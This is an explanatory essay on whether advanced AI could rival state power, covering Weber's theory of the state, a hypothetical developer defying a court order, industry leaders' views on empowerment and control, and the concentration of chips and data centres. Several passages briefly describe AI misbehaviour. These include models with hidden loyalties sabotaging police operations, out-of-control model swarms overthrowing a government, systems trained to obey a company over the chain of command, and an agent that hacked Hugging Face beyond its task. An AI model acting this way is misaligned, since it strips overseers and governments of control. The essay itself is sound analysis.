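# Could advanced AI become a rival to government power? Empowerment, control and concentration

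## What would it mean for AI to rival a government?

In a working state today, the government taxes, polices and makes law for everyone on its territory, and no company or private group can openly refuse to obey it for long. Some researchers and executives at artificial intelligence (AI) companies think advanced AI could make a company, a small group or the AI systems themselves strong enough to refuse. Others expect governments to take control of the technology and become more powerful.

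People who already describe AI as a rival to government mean different things by it. *AI supremacy* (2026), an opinion piece in the Korea Times, calls AI a new centre of power beside governments and markets, largely because algorithms influence what people read, buy and hope for. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) says that AI companies are beginning to rival states in political, economic and technical power, but rejects the idea that firms and states are simply adversaries. Both descriptions may be accurate, but neither settles whether governments keep final authority over AI, since a court can still order a company to switch off an algorithm that shapes what a whole country thinks about.

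Under a stricter test, a rival power centre is an actor other than the government that can refuse the government's lawful commands and that the government cannot force to comply. Applying this test requires knowing what means a government has to compel obedience.

### What a state's power consists of

Discussions of what makes a state usually start with *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture the German sociologist Max Weber gave in Munich in 1919. Weber defined the state by its means rather than its goals. He described it as a community of people that, inside a given territory, "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force".

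Under this monopoly, people other than soldiers and police, such as security guards, may use force, but only as far as the state permits. "Legitimate" means that people consider the force rightful, so a gang that runs a street is not a small state. "Successfully" means that the state must hold the monopoly in practice. If armed men in one province ignore the government's orders and nothing happens to them, the government has lost its monopoly there, even if the constitution grants it one.

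Weber did not think that states rely on force from day to day. In a lecture abridged in Hurst (2019), *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology*, he says that besides weapons, rulers need staff who obey and the material goods of administration and war. Staff obey partly for pay and honour and for fear of losing both. Early rulers often had to share control of the material goods with nobles, who owned their own and so had a power base to use against the king. The modern state grew as monarchs took armies, offices and finances out of private hands. Rivals to central government were once common, and the worry is that AI might put such means back into private hands.

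Force also depends on less visible powers. Governments use taxes to pay soldiers, laws to set out what they require before anyone has to be compelled, and information (registers, statistics, intelligence) to know whom to tax and where to send the police. Legitimacy keeps all this affordable, because most people obey without seeing a policeman. Weber named three grounds for this obedience: tradition, devotion to an exceptional leader, and belief in properly made rules, which is the ground modern officials rely on.

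Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, sort power into five kinds and list what each type of actor holds. In shortened form:

| Kind of power | The state | Companies | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | taxation, spending, market regulation | capital, pricing, employment | steering of resources, automated purchasing |
| Knowledge | statistics, classification, research funding | data, proprietary algorithms | synthetic data, inference |
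| Narrative | public communication, education, media regulation | marketing, platform design | ranking of content, synthetic media |
| Authority by consent | courts, police, sovereignty | contracts, internal governance | decisions that people delegate |
| Physical | army, police, control of infrastructure | ownership of infrastructure and logistics | robots, software that controls machinery |

Companies look strong in the first three rows. In the last two, they mostly rely on the state: courts enforce their contracts, and the police would remove anyone who tried to take their data centres. Companies lack hard power, the ability to compel others by force or the threat of force.

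### The technical terms

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs such as text, predictions or decisions. It stores what it has learned in a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, so anyone who copies the file has copied the model.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some definitions are broader; *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, also includes leading specialised models and the robots built on them. A developer is a company that trains frontier AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI.

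Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Unlike software, it is bulky and fixed in place, and it uses a lot of electricity. This makes it the part of an AI business that a government can most easily find and shut down.

Many developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that users can also modify such a model without restriction. Once people have downloaded copies, neither the developer nor a government can recall them.

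An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision. It may write files, act on websites or pass work to other agents. Agents matter politically because they can do work that an organisation would otherwise need staff for, and Weber saw that staff must be willing to do their work.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, but the term does not specify whose goals those are. A model perfectly aligned with one chief executive would serve only that person.

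Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that this "is starting to happen across the industry". rahulxyz (2026) quotes the passage in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* and advises readers to ignore what developers say about risk, since they keep speeding up. If the process takes hold, it could widen the gap between competitors. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) says the leading developers are now within a few months of one another, and argues that when progress is very fast, the same few months amount to a much larger difference in capability.

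### Influence, dependence and defiance

A company has influence over a government when it changes what the government decides. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. If he is right that the companies got the rules they wanted, they had a good deal of influence, but Congress could still replace the commitment with a statute. Companies can also influence governments less visibly. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, points out that developers understand their systems better than regulators do and could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt or constrain the governments' own.

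Dependence is a separate condition, in which a government cannot do its own work without a supplier's product. Sharma and Monalisa argue in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that public authority increasingly works through systems built by private firms, though they deny that technology companies are replacing the state. This dependence is close to universal outside the United States and China. Those two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and almost every other state reaches frontier systems through cloud services and programming interfaces that somebody else can shut off.

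A government that depends on an AI supplier gives that supplier bargaining power. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, warn that whoever controls indispensable AI infrastructure could dictate terms and resist governance. The supplier's bargaining power depends on how long the government would need to find a replacement and on what the supplier needs from the government. A developer needs courts, electricity, imported chips and customers who are legally allowed to pay it.

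Defiance begins when an actor openly refuses a lawful command and the government uses the means it has but still fails to enforce it. A company that fights an order in court is not defying the government, because it is asking one branch of the state to restrain another and it accepts the verdict. A tax cheat whom nobody has caught is not defying it either, because he is safe only until an inspector looks. Defiance does not require an army, since it may be enough for an actor to be out of the government's reach or too necessary to punish.

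Whether AI rivals a government can also depend on which government it is. Segal suggests that developers could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxation or content rules. A company that did this might still obey the US government.

Of influence, dependence and defiance, only defiance makes a rival power centre. The distinction is useful in practice because a government can respond to influence with lobbying rules and to dependence with a second supplier, but both remedies work only if its rules are still obeyed.

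### Who the rival could be

Amodei himself has named AI companies as a risk, placing them just after authoritarian governments. His reasons, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), are that they control large data centres, train the models, know best how to use them and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. Cotra describes how a developer might become able to defy a government. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, authorities will need AI to protect people from AI. If one developer pulls far ahead, the police and the army will have only one supplier whose product is good enough. The company could then train the systems it sells to obey the company over the chain of command. Or it could sell nothing and use its best model to develop new weapons.

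The objection is that a government would act to stop this. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) argues that a company would first have to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. In Mint's *Anthropic isn’t the end of man*, a columnist expects Washington to strictly control any public release of really powerful models, because AI arrived when the security establishment already treated computer networks as vital. Developers also start with modest economic resources compared with states. No company earns as much as one per cent of world output, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

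Individuals and small groups start with far less. They cannot train a frontier model, but they can download an open-weight one, and *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that attackers keep near-frontier capability even when a state loses access to the frontier for its own defence. Cotra imagines drones intelligent enough to hunt down anyone anywhere. But a group can do terrible damage without becoming a rival to the state. A bomber who escapes, for example, remains subject to its power. To be a rival, a group would have to hold out after the government knew who and where it was, as some armed gangs do now in places where the police dare not go.

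The third candidate is a faction inside the state, such as a president, a general or a security service. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* observes that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, whose ability to refuse spreads some power through society. AI systems loyal to one person could replace these people. A president who ignores the courts and the legislature is acting against the lawful government, so a faction of this kind can meet the definition of a rival even though it belongs to the government. Such a faction usually wants to become the government, whereas a company might be content to be left alone.

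The loose and strict senses also differ for AI systems themselves. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count an AI system as an actor when others must arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. A bank's fraud-detection software that freezes accounts meets this definition, as did the algorithm that the British government used in 2020 to assign grades to students whose exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic. That algorithm had great power over the students but none over the government, which dropped it after a public outcry. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further, claiming that the power of autonomous AI neither comes from law nor needs its permission, and so can bypass the state. This may describe how such systems work, but the law may still be able to stop a power it did not grant.

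Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, has described a case that would meet the strict test. In lectures in November 2026, he warned that a swarm of AI models out of human control could try to overthrow a government and might succeed (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Such systems would have to survive an attempt to switch them off.

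The candidates can also combine. A developer's chief executive might ally with a head of government, or a faction's AI systems might stop obeying the faction.

### A company that refuses an order

Take an invented developer, Corvane. The legislature of its home country passes a law that lets the defence ministry take custody of any model with dangerous hacking abilities. A court orders Corvane to hand over the weights of its best model within thirty days. The company appeals and loses. On the thirtieth day its chief executive announces that she will not comply.

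Nobody can yet tell whether Corvane is a rival or a stubborn supplier, because a refusal shows only what the company wants. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes a real parallel from September 2026, when a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he might give it to "the right combination of governments", since a single government could abuse it just as easily as a single company, then added that he meant joint oversight more than a handover. His answer does not show whether Anthropic could hold out against an order.

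Corvane's ability to resist the government depends first on where its servers, bank accounts and executives are. If they are all in the country, police can enter the data centre, a judge can freeze the money, and technicians can copy the weights. If Corvane has moved the weights abroad, the outcome depends largely on the host country, which may turn out to be the government's real rival. The chief executive could also delete the model to keep it from the ministry, but she would go to prison and her company would lose its most valuable asset.

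Corvane's power also depends on what would stop working if it cut off its service. If the tax office uses the model to sort correspondence and a competitor could take over within a week, the company's threat is close to worthless. But if air defence runs on the model and the nearest substitute is two years away, every measure against Corvane also endangers the country's safety, and the minister may prefer to drop the order.

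The third fact, which is harder to observe, is whom the copies already working inside the government obey. If the system that plans police operations is secretly loyal to Corvane, the raid may go wrong before officers arrive. The loyalty of the company's own workforce matters too. Human engineers have families and fear prison, so a prosecutor can persuade them to cooperate one by one, which is far harder if AI agents do nearly all the work. It would also matter whether Corvane could threaten anyone with weapons or cyberattacks, and whether soldiers and the public thought the order legitimate enough to enforce.

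If the servers are in the country, a substitute is available and there are no hidden loyalties, Corvane is only a stubborn supplier, and the state can end the dispute by forcing entry to its premises. If all three conditions are reversed, Corvane is a rival, even if it has never used force. The harder cases fall in between. If the ministry gives way because it needs eighteen months to build a replacement, Corvane is a rival power centre during that time with respect to this one command, even though it pays its taxes and obeys every other law. Whether the rivalry ends on schedule depends on how Corvane uses those months, since a developer whose model keeps improving can also use the time to become harder to replace.

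## What do people mean by AI that empowers and AI that controls?

Corvane's quarrel is between a company and a state, and most citizens could only watch it. When the heads of real developers talk about power, they usually focus on citizens and describe a choice between AI that empowers people and AI that controls them. Empowerment means that a person or group can do more by their own choice. "Control" is less clear because it can mean people directing AI systems, authorities restricting access to AI, or somebody using AI to direct people. A policy can increase one of these kinds of control while reducing another.

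### Zuckerberg's personal superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that would outperform people at almost every intellectual task. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, promising everyone an AI of their own that would know their goals and help to reach them. He wrote that others in the industry wanted superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live on handouts. But he also wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a sign that the company might publish fewer open-weight models. For a time Meta did offer its models only through programming interfaces, according to PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers.

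Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* gave a fuller version on 10 August 2026, a few weeks after an advertising campaign that Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) describes as setting Meta against competitors who promote fear. Zuckerberg argues that because people disagree about what a good life is, a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others', so it could not be good to everyone. "There is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence," he writes. He thinks safety should come instead from a balance of power, with very many people and businesses using agents to pursue their own goals and keep each other in check.

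He supports this with two thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, if only one person had a superhuman hacking tool, they could break into almost any system, but if everyone had it, system owners would use it to find and fix the holes first. On this view, the most dangerous developer is one that trains a powerful model and keeps it for itself, even if its reasons sound responsible.

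Zuckerberg also wants to change what alignment means. He complains that one leading model refused to help draft a letter to school parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. He argues that an agent should share its user's goals rather than the company's, within legal and safety limits.

His proposal still gives the government a role. Developers would give it unfinished versions of new models during training, along with engineers, so that officials could repair critical systems before the public release. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for each release. But he opposes delays, and says slowing American releases by even a month could let foreign developers take the lead.

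The argument suits Meta's business. PPC Land reports that the company took in $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, and that the letter does not contain the word "advertising". An agent that knows a person's health, finances and plans would be very valuable to a company that sells advertisements, although Zuckerberg promises a private mode that even Meta could not read. PPC Land asks whose goals would win when such an agent shops for its user and encounters Meta's advertising system. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Fortune (2026) that Zuckerberg is right about open source, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

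### Altman's two bad outcomes

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the contrast more starkly in August, when he said the current fight is over whether the world heads towards "AI authoritarianism or liberty", as quoted in News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). In a keynote speech in India, summarised in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*, he called democratising AI the only fair and safe path. He also estimated that data centres might hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028.

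Altman gave an interview to the podcaster David Senra later in August. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*, Altman worries that AI could escape human control, but thinks fear of this could itself concentrate power. He said frightened people feel a need to protect the world and start to say, "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety." He thinks "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". Wheatley took the remark about frightened people as a veiled attack on Amodei, and TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* presented Altman as an opponent of government regulation.

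Three weeks later his position sounded different. In posts on 14 September, quoted by NDTV, he named two ways AI could go very badly. People could lose control of the future to AI, or one person, company or country could use a very powerful AI to impose its outlook on everyone else. He saw a "narrow middle path" between them. He supported federal safety requirements for frontier AI and welcomed independent auditors. He also said OpenAI now writes safety cases, which are reasoned arguments that a system is safe enough, before training runs it expects to raise capability significantly. These views are consistent with his August remarks only if some safety rules restrict liberty only slightly. The obvious candidates are rules that bind developers but not users.

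In October Altman described three possible endgames for AI to his staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Correio do Estado, gives the details. One is an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Another is a joint laboratory run by the leading developers, modelled on the European physics centre CERN. In the third, one company's AI improves itself until the company can "melt everyone else's GPUs", meaning it can stop competitors from using the chips they need. Altman called this third outcome terrible and seemed to favour the inspectorate.

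On 29 October, Altman argued against a single superintelligence in a conversation with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes him as preferring "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one mind of enormous power. He argued that society is robust because many people check one another and work together. He had worried that AI would drift towards one central mind, but now found teams of agents more promising. He did not claim that numbers alone would make AI safe. He said that isolating a powerful model works up to a point and monitoring works somewhat further, but that people ultimately need real confidence that the models want humans to stay in charge. According to the transcript in Cheeky Pint (2026), *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, he also admitted that his industry had not explained well why the possible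 harm is worth risking.

OpenAI would benefit from a world with a trillion agents because it could be paid to run them. Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same conversation, says the company is designing its own chips and building its own data centres. Its most powerful models remain closed, and News Anyway reports that it has filed confidentially to sell shares to the public at a valuation near a trillion dollars. Altman holds no shares. Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) recounts that he told the Indian podcaster Raj Shamani in November that this had been a mistake, because it confused people about his motives. He also said in that interview that the world is better off with several competing AI efforts. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* sets this beside his claim, also to Shamani,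 that OpenAI has the most users and the best technology from chips to models.

Shamani also asked why so many of OpenAI's early leaders had left to found competitors. Altman answered that people come to trust only themselves with something so important. He said each thinks another's approach is bad and so cannot let that person accumulate power. If Altman is right, the competition he praises exists partly because the leaders of these companies do not believe one another's promises.

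### A balance of power inside OpenAI

Dean Ball, a member of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, makes the most careful case for empowerment in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026). The essay appeared on a company blog, but Ball speaks for himself in it. He shares Forethought's worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers need, and adds that it could replace taxpayers too. If data centres produced the state's revenue, people could lose their influence even if they still voted.

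Ball wants power to be balanced, not scattered as widely as possible. He compares the American founders' design to a solar system, in which moons circle planets and planets circle a sun, so that large bodies exist but hold each other in place. He writes that the balance is wrong if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands of people, or if people lack broad access to the tools they use to express their freedom. He accepts collective action against a small class of serious risks, provided it stays narrow. He also wants high-stakes actions by AI systems to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, while keeping anonymous use in many settings. These aims are in tension, as he admits his principles generally are.

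### Amodei's case for safeguards

Amodei is on the other side of the supposed divide. In a June 2026 essay, Wheatley reports, he warned that Anthropic's new Mythos model presented "very real risks" to cybersecurity and could, in the wrong hands, seriously damage finance, infrastructure and national security. He has become one of the industry's leading advocates of government regulation.

Such safeguards may protect freedom in two ways. First, an attack that shuts down a bank or hospital leaves the people who rely on it with fewer choices, so keeping a weapon from the attacker can leave everyone else freer. Second, oversight can protect the public from the developer. NDTV reports that Anthropic wants outside evaluators with deep access to AI companies to check whether those companies keep their safety commitments. Such a rule takes nothing away from users, so the complaint about trading liberty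 for safety hardly applies to it.

Amodei is uneasy about companies like his own. In a February 2026 podcast interview reported by Gupta, a journalist at Mint, Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI. He said it had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident", with a certain randomness in who ended up leading the companies. He added that governments had not acted because the public did not know the risks. Amodei shares the fear of concentration that Altman and Zuckerberg express, and all three accept some safeguards, but they disagree about which ones and who should decide.

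Anthropic has interests here too. It has never released an open-weight model, and cheap Chinese open-weight models compete with its products. It did not sign a July 2026 letter in which dozens of companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, asked policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. According to News Anyway, Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Strict rules on powerful models could burden its cheaper competitors, just as loose rules would help Meta distribute its agents.

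An argument can be sound even if it profits the person making it. But the points Zuckerberg, Altman and Amodei concede against their own interest are better evidence of what they believe than claims that would also serve as advertising. Zuckerberg has admitted that some models may be too dangerous to publish, Altman has said that safety will make development slower and more expensive, and Amodei has said that people in his position have too much power.

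### Three meanings of control

When Altman says that people should "deeply control the future", he means a good kind of control, in which people direct AI systems and can correct them and switch them off. Nearly everyone in the debate wants more of that. A second kind is control over access, where a government, or a developer acting as gatekeeper, decides who may use which AI abilities. A third is the use of AI to direct people, as when a police force uses it to follow everyone's movements or a platform uses it to steer what voters read.

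The contrast between empowerment and control is persuasive largely because it treats different kinds of control as one. Most people dislike the idea of being directed by a machine, and that dislike easily extends to rules that keep hacking tools from strangers. But a state can restrict dangerous tools without monitoring people, as when it licenses explosives, and it can monitor all its citizens while still letting them use excellent chatbots.

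Four policies from the current debate show how the meanings differ. The entries are rough judgements that depend on how a government designs each policy.

| Policy | People directing AI systems | Authorities restricting access | AI used to direct people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release of weights | More for each user, but nobody can correct or recall the copies | Very little | Harder for a single supplier, easier for anyone who wants a private tool |
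| Restricted access to cyber capabilities | Somewhat more, if the developer monitors approved users | High, but for one ability | Little change, though approved users could still spy |
| Mandatory audits | More, if auditors can test whether models obey | Low, unless release depends on passing | Less, if auditors search for manipulation and hidden loyalties |
| A government-run project | More for officials, and for citizens only through them | High | The greatest risk, because the same state commands the police |

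No policy in the table only empowers or only controls. Open release frees users from the supplier's control, but it also puts malicious users beyond anyone's control. A government project might keep a dangerous system under firm human control while giving officials a way to control the public. A laboratory run jointly by several countries would reduce that danger only if the partners could stop one another from using the system this way.

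Mandatory audits do best because they strengthen human direction of AI and need not restrict the public much. This may be why people who agree on little else support them. Besides Altman and Amodei, supporters of independent evaluators include Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to NDTV. But audits only produce information, and somebody must still have the power to act on it.

Zuckerberg's plan to show unfinished models to the government is harder to classify as empowering or controlling. It restricts nobody, and he presents it as a way to avoid delays for the public. But the government would get the newest capabilities first, and he accepts that it may need a period of advantage in using them. By his own reasoning about lawyers and hackers, a head start for one party upsets the balance. He may think a short head start is harmless, but his letter sets no limit on how long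 it could last.

### How a billion users can share one master

A product can be available to everyone while a few people control the model behind it. When someone uses an AI assistant, the request goes to a data centre, where a copy of the model produces an answer. Users choose what to ask, but the developer decides how the model is trained, which requests it refuses, what it does when instructions are unclear, how much each answer costs and when a new version replaces the old one. A shopkeeper who uses the assistant to write advertisements, do the accounts and answer customers may be far more capable than before. But if the developer changes one setting overnight, a million shopkeepers get different advice without having had any say in the change.

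OpenAI has published its own version of this arrangement in its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. The update of 29 October 2026 organises the Spec around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Human agency means helping users make their own decisions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the Spec. A model that helps someone compare job offers may remember that the person likes predictable hours, but it should make the assumption visible and let the person correct it.

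The Model Spec also ranks the people who give instructions. OpenAI sets the outer limits, businesses that build applications on the model set narrower ones, and users work within both. OpenAI had defended this chain of command in March, writing that if its models decided which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, the company would be judging morality at a very broad level. That is a serious reason, and it favours users over a preachy machine, but the company still writes the rules at the top. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compared the old and new versions line by line and found the hierarchy essentially unchanged, with the Model Spec still the only source of instructions at the highest level. Users can override many defaults but not these top-level instructions. OpenAI also says that its current models do not yet fully follow the document, so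 even OpenAI cannot count on getting the behaviour it specified.

Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* criticises Meta on the grounds that "access is not power", meaning that having an agent supplied by a giant platform is not the same as having personal control over AI. Zuckerberg expects the market to close this gap. He reasons that people will not trust an agent with their private affairs if it works against them, so if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, developers must have solved alignment with individuals' interests. But widespread use would show only that people trust the agents, and they could be wrong to do so. An agent that favoured its maker's partners in one recommendation out of fifty could keep nearly all its users, because none of them sees the other users' recommendations.

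Users can also have very unequal access. Meta plans a free version for billions of people and an auction for those who want to buy more compute. Everyone would then have an agent, but a large company could set ten thousand of them to work on a lawsuit while its opponent had one. PPC Land points out that Zuckerberg's thought experiments compare a single owner with universal ownership and leave out this middle case, which is the most likely one.

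Open weights give users more control, but users still depend on someone else to publish the next model. Zuckerberg has promised to release "some" open models "soon", but he could stop again.

### What the contrast gets right and wrong

The contrast is most persuasive as a warning about restrictions. When an authority bars the public from an ability, the developer keeps it and the government probably has it too. Both can say that the evidence for the danger is too sensitive to show. Those who benefit from the restriction then decide when to lift it. If AI also replaced the soldiers and clerks who could stop them by refusing to cooperate, as Ball fears, an old safeguard would be gone. Anyone who fears an overly powerful state therefore has good reason to ask who will be able to do more, and who less, after each safety measure.

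Wide access can also make people safer. Small water companies and schools will never be the first to get help from government engineers, and their own staff can repair their systems only if they have good tools. Zuckerberg points to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident in the summer of 2026. But CNA notes that the incident began when an autonomous OpenAI agent hacked the company during a test, and Ball concludes that agents can exceed their tasks and build on each other's discoveries in ways their operators did not authorise. Open models helped Hugging Face respond, but wider access would not have prevented the attack, which came from a failure to direct AI.

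The contrast between AI that empowers and AI that controls fails where attack is easier than defence. Two opposing lawyers balance each other because a judge hears both. Software can work similarly, since one repair can protect millions of computers if people install it in time. But if everyone had an assistant able to design a dangerous virus, a neighbour's assistant would not make anyone immune, because a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and injected. Zuckerberg treats this risk with more caution than the others. He wants limits on dangerous physical materials and faster approval of cures. He also says the strategy should change if harmful examples begin to appear, but with an infectious disease the first example could be a pandemic.

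Self-improving AI threatens the balance in another way, which Zuckerberg himself describes. Such a system, he writes, might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence from the same amount of power. Suppose it ran on two per cent of the world's compute. It would then produce twice as much as all the world's compute had before, while everyone else combined would produce 98 per cent of that earlier total. Even with one per cent, it would match everyone else. He proposes that developers build so much capacity that the "significant majority" can serve people's own goals, but PPC Land observes that he doesn't define that share or say how anyone would verify it. Even if most of the chips served people's own goals, people would have most of the intelligence only if the developer passed the improvement on to everybody's agents, and a developer that wanted to dominate would have every reason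 not to.

Some critics reject Meta's description of its approach as "empowerment". Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Meta's path is one of "human replacement and disempowerment". He wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI and steer development towards tools that people can control. Aguirre and Meta both say they support individual flourishing, but Aguirre would stop companies from building the superintelligent agents that Meta wants to give everyone.

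Altman's trillion AIs and Zuckerberg's billions of agents can act as checks only if they are also independent of one another. A trillion agents running on the same weights would share the same blind spots, and one hidden instruction could make them all act toward the same goal. Zuckerberg partly grants this when he says the balance would be stronger with several frontier developers whose models have different values. Giving everyone an agent therefore cannot produce the balance he wants unless enough companies can also train the models without one another's permission.

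## How concentrated is control of advanced AI today?

To train a frontier model, a company needs advanced chips, data centres to house them and the money to pay for both. Customers then determine how much the model earns, and whoever holds the votes in the company decides what happens to it. Control can be concentrated at some of these layers but not others. For example, a few companies may own most of the data centres while the best model comes from a different developer every couple of months.

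Auditors have checked few of the latest figures. Companies listed in the United States must have their annual accounts audited, but they normally publish quarterly results without an audit. OpenAI is still private, so the public learns its figures mostly from people who have seen its investor presentations.

### Chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Revenue doesn't measure market share, but Nvidia's profits suggest that it faces little competition. Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, so customers paid about four times what the products cost to make. They would be unlikely to pay that much if they had a good alternative.

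The supply chain is even more concentrated upstream of Nvidia. Nvidia has no chip factories and relies mainly on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which needs chip-printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia is also reserving supplies far ahead, and its purchase commitments grew from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months. It attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. Smaller chip designers may find that Nvidia has already bought the memory they need.

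Nvidia's customers are more varied than its suppliers. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the quarter. Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. However, some of those smaller clouds rent their chips to the big developers.

Google's tensor processing unit is the most serious alternative to Nvidia's chips. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) cites reports that it could bring in $75 billion of sales in 2027. Nvidia already sells more than that to data centres in three months.

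### Data centres

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $720–740 billion, up from a little over $640 billion in January. Capital expenditure is spending on lasting things such as buildings and machines. The quarterly figures in the table come from Business Standard and from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Free cash flow is the money a business has left after paying for its operations and capital expenditure.

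| Company | Capital expenditure, July–September 2026 | Plan for all of 2026 | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

The four companies spent about $207 billion in the quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Most of this went on chips and server sites, and some on things like warehouses. Hardly anyone else can spend on this scale. The nearest is SpaceX, which owns xAI and plans to spend $88.1 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee. Even if it does, only five companies will be spending at this level.

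Investors limit how much these companies can spend, however. Three of the four spent more than their businesses brought in, and when they published their results, investors cut their combined market value by about $900 billion. Alphabet now plans to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta $95 billion. If investors lost patience, construction would slow down, whatever the chief executives wanted.

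Developers without enough data centres of their own have to rent them. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That is around thirteen years of revenue at its current pace. The deals include some with Amazon and Google, so Anthropic rents computers from a company whose models compete with its own.

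The suppliers also often finance their customers, an arrangement that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, called "circular financing" in a speech in Milan in November. Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger 'Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales'* reports that hyperscalers and chipmakers have put more than $100 billion into AI developers and young cloud companies, which use the money to rent or buy computing power from their investors. This funding is critical to the companies that receive it, though the sums are small for the investors.

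Debjani Ghosh, of the Indian government's policy institute NITI Aayog, complained in a post quoted by Asianet Newsable that one company, which she did not name, is becoming "the de facto bank of AI". Her main worry is that nobody can tell real demand from money circulating among the same companies. The arrangement also means that the number of developers overstates how many are independent. Two competitors that rent infrastructure from the same company and rely on its investment could both be in trouble if it withdrew its support.

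### The best model

The lead in frontier model capability is far more contested. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that it changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

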